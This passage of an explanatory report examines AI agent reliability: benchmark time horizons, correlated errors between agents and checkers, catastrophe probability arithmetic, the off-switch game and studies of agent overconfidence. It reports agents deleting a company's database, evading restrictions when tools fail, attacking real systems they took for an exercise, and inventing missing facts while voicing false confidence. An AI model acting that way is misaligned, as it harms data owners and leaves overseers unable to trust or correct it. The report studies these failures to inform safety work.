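Agents could improve rapidly under all four curves. Hamilton found that more capable models had lower hazard rates overall but much the same k. If k stays fixed and horizons keep doubling every 131 days, agents would go from 50% to 99% success on ten-hour tasks in about 2.2 years if the hazard rate is constant, or about 3.7 years if k is 0.6. This supports DeepMind's premise that more capable systems will make fewer mistakes at a given task, though the projection assumes that a trend measured at 50% success also holds at 99%.

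### Why the data cannot settle which curve is right

Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic curves on fourteen models, and each fitted better for seven. The curves nearly coincide around the 50% mark and separate at the ends, where there is little data. Ord notes that the 99% horizon from the Weibull fit can be a twentieth of the log-logistic figure. He slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he thinks the main lesson is that nobody knows which is right.

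More data could in principle distinguish the curves, but Hamilton estimated that doing so at failure rates of around 0.01% would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably unrelated to one another. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, the tasks would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. In a set of 100 tasks, for example, a single impossible one would stop even a perfect agent from scoring above 99%.

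Occasional failures on easy tasks already distort the estimates. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record was strictly better, because the fitted curve no longer had to flatten to account for occasional failures on trivial tasks.

Some lapses may be unrelated to task length. METR cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts, and it tried a curve that caps success at 99.5%. An agent with such a cap would have no 99.9% horizon, because it could not reach 99.9% success on even the shortest tasks.

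For some tasks, the time a person needs is also a poor guide to how hard the task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking a person 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. The nine-minute estimate falls within this range, so an agent that was 99% reliable on nine-minute tasks might be nearly as reliable on 30-minute tasks, or no more reliable on two-minute tasks.

Even the falling hazard rate might be an artefact. The analyses use only whether each run passed or failed, not when it went wrong. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on every task, but a much lower one for some kinds of work than for others. Among very long tasks, it would complete almost only the kinds with low hazard rates. The combined success rate would then fall more slowly than it would under a single constant rate, even though the agent never became less likely to fail as it worked. Ord raised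 this possibility in his original paper.

These curves are unreliable at their far ends. With a k of 0.37, a person who completed ten-hour tasks half the time would have a 99% horizon of less than half a second. The nine-minute and half-minute figures are better read as evidence that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to high reliability.

### Failure rates at real work

METR chose tasks that a computer can score, with clear instructions and little need for background knowledge, but most jobs are messier. METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, so some work that passes its tests would not satisfy an employer.

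Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates that benchmarks would predict an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also compares OpenAI's figure with the 26.7 hours projected for the best models in September, which is 133 times as long. This implies that OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

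These ratios are rough. Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, which critics said may not suit the purpose. Critics also said that some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible.

Newer models still fall short in other tests of real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

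### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

A success rate does not show whether an agent would succeed at the same task again, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured both separately. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and also varied the conditions.

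| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated the same task | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Calibration improved clearly, discrimination only on customer service |
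| Safety | Had an AI model look for broken rules and rate their severity | Recent leading models broke far fewer rules |

An agent that succeeds at a fraction p of its attempts at a task gets a consistency score of (2p − 1)². It scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Consistency matters most when an agent has to be right every time. If its errors are independent, an agent that succeeds 97% of the time will succeed three times in a row only 91% of the time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

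Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to attempts that succeed. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence is no help in deciding when to defer to a person. On GAIA, discrimination had not improved noticeably and was worse in some of the newest models.

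Rabanser and colleagues tested models released up to mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the results may not hold for later models. They used only one set-up for each benchmark and only 26 customer service tasks. The separate measurements are still useful, because an average would hide that the results were encouraging for calibration and rule-keeping but discouraging for consistency.

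### Failing a task and causing harm

Most failures in these studies would do little damage. An OpenAI agent that cannot finish a piece of research code mainly wastes some of a researcher's time. Even in the customer service tests, where agents could issue refunds and cancel bookings, most rule violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Reading METR's 50% horizons as the chance of an accident would therefore greatly overestimate the danger.

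METR's scoring treats harmless and harmful failures alike. An agent fails the task whether it gives up and reports the problem or wipes the disk. A high success rate can also hide harm, because an agent may finish its task and damage something else along the way. For example, Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness to faults by comparing success rates with and without them. An agent that got past a fault by evading a restriction could score well on that measure. This may partly explain why most of their models seemed to handle faults well, while Jha and colleagues, who examined what agents did after a fault, found unsafe behaviour in most runs.

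The length of a task is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated to have a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A person could have deleted the same storage volume in moments, and could have checked its contents in not much longer. The damage came from what the agent had access to and its wrong guess about it, and a time horizon measures neither.

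Harmful mistakes are also likely to be too rare for these tests to measure. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. But they had only 130 customer service runs for each model under standard conditions. If a model caused no severe harm in 130 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 2%. METR's evaluations involve roughly 1,000 runs per model, which would lower that limit to about 0.3%. Both limits should be higher in practice, because repeated runs of the same task tend to turn out the same way and so add less information than new tasks.

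Even much lower failure rates would matter for an agent that many people use. Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls included about 8,000 actions that appeared irreversible. If agents got one in 1,000 of those badly wrong, the sample would contain about eight serious accidents. A test of 130 such actions would most likely find none.

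## From error rates to the probability of a catastrophe

To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, someone has to combine an agent's error rate with how often it acts, how much damage its errors could do and how often anyone catches them. The simplest method is to multiply four numbers:

Expected catastrophes per year = consequential actions per year × chance of a serious error per action × share of serious errors that would be catastrophic if uncaught × share of those that nobody catches.

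A consequential action is one where an error could do serious damage, such as deleting a storage volume or loading a power line. Suppose, for illustration, that agents take a million of these actions a year and get 1 in 10,000 seriously wrong, which makes 100 serious errors. If 1 in 1,000 of these errors would be catastrophic when uncaught, the expected number of catastrophes without checks is 0.1 a year. A checker that misses 1 in 100 of these errors reduces that to 0.001 a year, or an average of one every thousand years.

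Now suppose the checker shares the agent's blind spots and misses half of these errors. The rate rises to 0.05 catastrophes a year, or one every 20 years, although the agent is no worse than before. If catastrophes occur independently, the chance of at least one in a decade rises from about 1% to 39%.

The multiplication is valid only if each number describes the cases that remain after the previous step. The checker's miss rate must be measured on potentially catastrophic errors, where it could be much higher than on errors in general. A checker can easily spot a command to wipe a whole disk, but it will find it harder to spot the error in a sensible plan based on an incomplete maintenance record, because it may be reading the same record.

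### What a clean record can show

An agent that completes n independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate, p, above zero. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which there would be no failures in n trials only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures. A single failure raises that to about 4.7 million trials.

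In the example with the good checker, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion per action, so testing it directly would take three billion clean trials. Testing the agent's error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take only 30,000. Estimating each number separately and multiplying them is attractive for this reason, but the product is no more reliable than the least reliable estimate.

The share of serious errors that could be catastrophic is especially hard to estimate. About a dozen well-publicised cases of agents deleting data did not come close to causing severe harm. If they were a random sample of serious errors, they would show only that the catastrophic share is below roughly 25%. Three thousand such cases would lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, but if they all came from software companies, they would still be weak evidence about power stations. We would learn more from examining what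 agents control than from counting past accidents.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. The average damage in a small sample is then a poor guide to the worst case. They also point out that converting a count of incidents into a rate requires a record of how much the system was used. For example, companies testing self-driving cars in California report both their mileage and the number of times a car left autonomous mode, and ranking the companies by that number gives a different order from ranking them by the number per mile.

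### The limits of testing

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

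Fixing bugs during testing does not solve this, because the bugs that remain are the rare ones. Butler and Finelli projected how long six programs would take to reach this level of reliability. Finding the last bug that mattered would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

AI agents may be easier to test than flight control systems in one respect. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, whereas an agent might take one consequential action a day, and its developers can simulate many of these days at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could in theory verify a slow system by running it much faster than real time. They calculate that a system receiving one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second, instead of more than a million years in real time.

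Three million simulated trials may therefore be affordable, but they have to be independent and realistic. Running 100 tasks 30,000 times each would be far less informative than running three million different tasks. Someone also has to judge whether each result was right, which can take longer than the trial itself.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that has run for time T without failure has a T/(T + t) chance of running for a further time t without failure, if its failure rate is constant and the observer knows nothing else about it. After one year without failure, a grid agent would have an even chance of getting through the next year without one, and a 1 in 11 chance of getting through the next ten years.

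An observer with good reasons to trust the system could expect more, but those reasons need evidence too. A developer's track record helps only a little. By another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas, if a developer's last eight systems all met some standard, the chance that the next one will meet it is only (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%.

Changing the system also weakens the evidence. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse that could make the system. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever someone changes an agent's model, instructions or tools. Developers release new models every few months, so an agent may rarely build up a long record with the same model.

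### Targets for aircraft and industrial control

Aviation and industrial control have numerical targets for very rare failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the aircraft figure comes from dividing an overall target, less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, among the possible causes. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can contribute at most one accident per billion flight hours.

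Industrial standards use safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The table's targets come from Sassofia (2024), which reproduces the European aircraft rules, and from Engineers Ireland's *safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis*. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the less demanding end of each range.

| System | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean evidence needed |
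|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft, each catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion hours |
| SIL 4 system that works continuously | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per hour | 300 million hours |
| SIL 4 system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per demand | 30,000 demands |
| SIL 3 system that acts only when needed | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per demand | 3,000 demands |

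The figures per hour and per demand are not directly comparable. An agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per action would match the aircraft figure only if it took one consequential action an hour. A system that acts on demand, such as a checker, is much easier to test, but a checker that misses 1 in 100 errors would still have a failure rate at least ten times too high for SIL 3.

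Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets the target of one failure per billion hours still has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

An AI developer could not simply adopt these numbers. The software company itemis explains that the SIL figures apply to random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out. Nobody can meaningfully put a probability on faults in the specification or the software, so the standard adds requirements for how engineers develop and verify the system. An agent's misjudgement is more like a software fault than a worn component, because every copy of the agent may repeat it in the same situation.

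The aircraft rules also require engineers to assume that any single component may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic. This requirement does not depend on estimating a failure rate. For AI, it would mean that no agent's misjudgement could cause a catastrophe by itself. Safety would then depend on whether the agent's backup failed at the same time.

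### Why errors coincide

Suppose a thousand agents each control a pump, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about one fails per day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in nine million. If they are copies with one shared fault that appears on 1 day in 1,000, all thousand fail together about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. A water company could easily cope with losing one pump a day, but perhaps not all of them at once.

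Real copies of a language model fall somewhere between these extremes because their output is partly random. Correlated errors are errors that many agents make together because of a shared cause. They can increase both the share of errors that would be catastrophic and the share that a checker misses.

Aerospace engineers had hoped to avoid such errors by having separate teams write several versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. As Butler and Finelli show, if three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. In practice, separately written versions did not fail independently. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

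This can happen without the teams copying one another. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version suggests that the input is hard and that the next version is more likely to fail too. Similarly, a missing maintenance record makes the input hard for every AI model that relies on that record, whichever company trained the model.

Testing may not reveal that versions fail together. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would conclude that the system was about 300 times more reliable than it was. Experiments can show that systems fail together, but they cannot establish independence when the failure rates are too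 low to observe.

Even a weak correlation matters when errors are rare. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p and q, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is:

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The same formula applies to an agent that errs in 1 in 10,000 decisions and a checker that errs in 1 in 100. If their errors are uncorrelated, the checker misses 1% of the agent's errors. With a correlation of just 0.05, it misses about half, which raises the expected number of catastrophes from 0.001 to 0.05 a year.

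### How often models make the same mistake

Copies of the same model can fail together very often. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between the agents' failures. Choosing that model from a different company did not weaken the link significantly further.

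*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a test of 15 models on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

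These shared errors may not show up as low confidence. In a small exploratory test of hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, both gave it with high confidence.

A larger panel of models helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A panel of k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ is worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6.

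All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of these items were probably ambiguous, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which they disagreed.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval: 3.0% to 8.1%). Predictions based on the correlations between pairs of models were only 2.1% to 2.3%.

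Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. In both rows of the table, any two models share exactly one error, the number expected if their errors were independent. But all three fail on the same question only in the top row.

| Model A is wrong on | Model B is wrong on | Model C is wrong on | All three are wrong on |
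|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | None |

A utility that compared its AI systems two at a time could therefore miss the risk that all of them would fail at once.

Voting can still protect against a weak model. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official hazard statements for chemicals. On substances with more than one statement, the best model had no failures in 70 runs, the middle one had 7 in 69 and the weakest had 30 in 70. A majority vote failed once in 70 runs, which was much better than the weakest model but no better than the best. The test covered only nine substances. The researchers add that the mechanism that combines the votes can also fail, and that adding agents cannot bring the system's failure rate below that mechanism's own.

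Nearly all these figures come from questions and short tasks, where errors were common enough to count. Nobody has measured the correlation between errors that would be catastrophic. It could be lower if the checker has information the agent lacks, or higher if both rely on the same faulty record.

### When a catastrophe becomes plausible

The inputs are too uncertain for a single forecast, but they show what would have to be true for a catastrophe to be plausible or for its probability to be negligible. All values below are illustrative.

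| Case | Consequential actions a year | Serious error rate | Catastrophic if uncaught | Share missed | Catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good checker | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| Checker with shared blind spots | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.05 |
| Better agents, much wider use | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
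| Better agents, little dangerous authority | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 | 0.0000005 |

Agents in the last two cases are a hundred times more reliable than those in the first two. If they were widely used and had dangerous authority, they would still cause a catastrophe every two years on average. Without that authority, the same agents with the same poor checker would cause one every two million years.

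DeepMind's researchers assume that few settings allow a handful of actions to cause severe harm, which amounts to assuming that only a tiny share of serious errors could be catastrophic. If they are right, and people keep agents out of those few settings, the risk is negligible even when agents are unreliable. But if companies and governments give agents enough authority for 1 in 1,000 serious errors to be catastrophic, safety depends on very low error rates and on checks that fail independently. Even in the case with the good checker, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1% per decade, which is hard to call negligible for an event that would significantly harm humanity.

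Faults shared by many agents need separate treatment because the multiplication covers only one action at a time. A thousand copies of an agent could each make an error that would be minor alone but catastrophic in combination. An analyst would have to estimate how often such a fault appears and how many agents it would affect at once.

Benchmark failure rates alone cannot show which of these cases applies, because they do not measure how much authority an agent has or how independent its checker is.

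## Knowing when to defer in unprecedented situations

An agent could avoid some serious errors by recognising the decisions it is likely to get wrong and deferring, which means handing them to a person or another system instead of acting. If the PocketOS agent had asked what the storage volume was for, the company would probably have kept its database. But an agent that asked about everything would save nobody any work, so it needs some way to decide when a question is worth asking.

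### How sure an agent should be

Suppose an action brings a benefit B if the agent is right and a loss L if it is wrong. Deferring costs c, for example in delay and in the person's time. If p is the agent's confidence that it is right, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. In the simplest version of the rule, deferring is worth −c, because the agent counts nothing for whatever the person then decides. The agent should therefore act only if:

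p > (L − c)/(B + L)

With a benefit of 1, a loss of 1,000 and a deferral penalty of 0.1, the threshold is about 99.9%. If the loss is only 1, the threshold falls to 45%.

This version undervalues deferral, because a good decision by the person also has value. If the person always decides correctly, the agent should act only when its confidence exceeds 1 − c/L, which is 99.99% in the example with the larger loss. If the person always makes the same mistakes as the agent, deferring loses 0.1 and gains nothing. Most people fall in between. An agent that is 99.98% confident has an expected loss of 0.2 from being wrong, so asking is worthwhile only if the person would catch more than half of its errors.

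At these stakes, small errors in confidence cause large losses. An agent that is 99.95% sure it is right would act under the simple rule. But if it is right only 99% of the time when it feels that sure, it loses about 9 per action on average, which is 90 times what it loses by asking.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed when a robot would choose to let a person overrule it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Both have the same goal, but only the person knows how much the action is worth to them.

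Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −50.

| Robot's choice | Result if the action is good | Result if the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person overseeing a robot is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person will stop the action only if it is harmful. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful, even if it is highly confident that the action is good.

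The game concerns uncertainty about what a person wants, whereas honest mistakes usually come from false beliefs about the world. The arithmetic is the same if the person knows a fact the agent lacks, such as that a power line is worn. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that a robot that knew a person's preferences exactly could still choose something disastrous if it lacked a key fact that the person had.

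The case for waiting weakens when the person makes mistakes. In the example above, suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 9 − 14q, so the robot does better to act at once if the person is wrong more than about 36% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, the limit drops to about 5%. A robot that is completely certain should bypass anyone who might wrongly stop it. This can be sensible. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong would bypass people for the same reason.

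Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting is:

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

E[π′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty about the action's value gives the robot a stronger reason to wait for the person's decision, provided the person is more likely to allow the action when its value is higher. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot has about that value and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

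Designers cannot solve the problem just by making a robot more uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted had a stronger incentive to wait but did less useful work. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the person knows less

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an agent has code that will delete files a person no longer wants. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows which version the code suits, but neither can tell the other. All four combinations of system version and code version are equally likely.

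| Computer runs | Code suits version 1.0 | Code suits version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code, which can crash the computer. So even a helpful agent working with a perfectly rational person should not always defer.

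If the agent could also say which code it had, the person could avoid both bad outcomes, and the average would rise to 2. An agent that asks for a decision should therefore also pass on what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without any loss. Giving the person more information, or allowing a little communication, sometimes means that the agent defers less under the best policy, although the average result never gets worse.

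### Why confidence fails in new situations

These models take the agent's confidence as given, but it is least reliable in situations unlike any the agent has met, because people can measure calibration only on cases they already have. If an agent claims to be 99.9% sure, confirming that it is right at least that often takes about 3,000 such decisions without an error, by the 3/n rule. A utility could collect those on ordinary days, but it could not collect many from days when a wildfire had cut three major lines at once, and the agent's ordinary record would be weak evidence of how it would do then. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list this kind of mismatch between training and use among the causes of language models' errors.

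A new situation may also look familiar to the agent. To a grid agent, a maintenance log with a missing entry looks like an ordinary log. The Claude models that attacked real systems in 2026 had classed them as part of something familiar, a cybersecurity exercise. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested how language models respond when a question omits something they need to know. When the models attempted an answer, they first stated an assumption or pointed out missing context only 5.7% of the time. Their wrong answers to these questions expressed doubt about as often as their wrong answers to complete questions.

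An agent can allow for everything it thinks might go wrong and still be overconfident. Suppose it is 99.99% sure that an action is safe, provided that it understands the situation correctly. If there is a 1% chance that its understanding is wrong, and a 50% chance that the action is safe in that case, the overall chance that the action is safe is about 99.5%. That is too low if the agent must be 99.9% sure before acting, but an agent that considered only the risks it had identified would go ahead.

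An agent that misunderstands its situation can also set the wrong confidence threshold for acting. If the PocketOS agent believed it was deleting only test data, it would have expected an error to do little harm. With the illustrative numbers above, it would have needed only 45% confidence to act, when the real stakes required 99.9%. Telling such an agent to take special care with customers' data would not help much, because it does not think it is handling any.

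### Calibration without discrimination

To defer well, an agent needs discrimination as well as calibration, because it has to tell its doubtful decisions from its safe ones.

Suppose two agents each face 1,000 decisions and would get 990 of them right. The first reports 99% confidence on every decision. It is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 99.9% it defers on all 1,000, for a net loss of 100. The second is nearly certain about the 990 it would get right and doubtful about the other 10. It defers only on those 10, for a net gain of 989. If either agent acted on every decision, it would have a net loss of 9,010.

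Developers can often correct poor calibration afterwards. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time when it claims 90% confidence, they can treat its 90% as 60%. This doesn't improve discrimination, the agent's ability to give higher confidence to actions that succeed than to actions that fail, because the actions stay in the same order.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models encourages overconfidence. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the deferral rule, this amounts to setting both the loss from a wrong answer and the penalty for deferring at zero. The threshold is then zero too, so a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined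 were graded this way, including SWE-bench, a test of software repairs.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A target of 90% would mean a penalty of 9 points, and a target of 99.9% would mean a penalty of 999. This is the deferral rule with a benefit of 1 and no penalty for deferring, and it makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence exceeds the target. They think penalties should ideally reflect the harm an error would cause in real use, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. An agent with broad authority has to estimate that harm itself for each action.

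*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that fits this explanation. The researchers tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that a model should have declined to answer definitively. In one example, a person states a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. The researchers created other questions by deleting necessary information from mathematics and science problems.

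Two models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it. They expressed more doubt in their written reasoning but still gave definite final answers. Letting them reason for longer generally improved their accuracy but made them worse at abstaining. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. An instruction describing when not to answer helped.

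The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the rates may have changed. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. This is encouraging in one respect, because a probe might detect doubts that a model does not express.

### Agents forecasting their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether agents can predict how their work will turn out. Three models attempted 100 difficult software tasks. For each task, another agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. The estimating agent could read files but not run tests.

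Discrimination in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
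| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

All three models were very overconfident, and their forecasts were of little use in predicting which attempts would succeed. Forecasts made after the work distinguished successes from failures slightly less well than those made before it, although the forecaster had more information. With only 100 tasks this could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the forecaster more confident. In one case the forecast rose from 45% to 82% once the code was finished, but the code failed.

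Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of its own success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, which was below its true success rate. The forecast fell about as much on tasks where it succeeded as on tasks where it failed. An operator who stepped in whenever the agent lost confidence would have interrupted much of its good work.

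Asking another model for a second opinion would not have solved the problem either. Before the work began, the three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers told the forecasters to look for bugs in the finished code, confident forecasts on failed tasks fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction merely lowered all forecasts by a similar amount, and a simple statistical correction produced much better calibration.

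In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their own estimates, so they were applying something like the deferral rule correctly, but to confidence figures that were too high. Newer and larger models were not generally better at distinguishing the two kinds of task, although Claude models showed some improvement.

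Later studies also found overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models forecast their success at command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, the gap between forecast and actual success ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, every model's forecast fell, but by less than its success rate. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a test of agents that carry out physical tasks, the models first forecast near-complete success, and their forecasts became more accurate as they worked. When they judged the final result, their stated confidence was still off by an average of 9 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model.

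An agent may be better at recognising a hard task than at noticing that it is failing an easy one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested this with small Qwen models in simulated household tasks. In the first few steps, one model was more confident on an easier task than on a harder one about 83% of the time. When the same task succeeded in some runs and failed in others, the model was more confident in a successful run than in a failed one only 61% of the time. This matters because agents have often done their worst damage during routine work.

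### Whether agents stop to ask

An agent may also fail to ask when it has good reason to. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that agents needed but let them ask for it. With complete information, leading models passed 75% to 89% of the tasks. When they had to decide whether to ask, they passed only 4% to 24%. The researchers then trained a smaller model with a reward for asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones. It improved at both asking and completing the tasks, including in areas outside its training, so this weakness may come largely from what developers train for.

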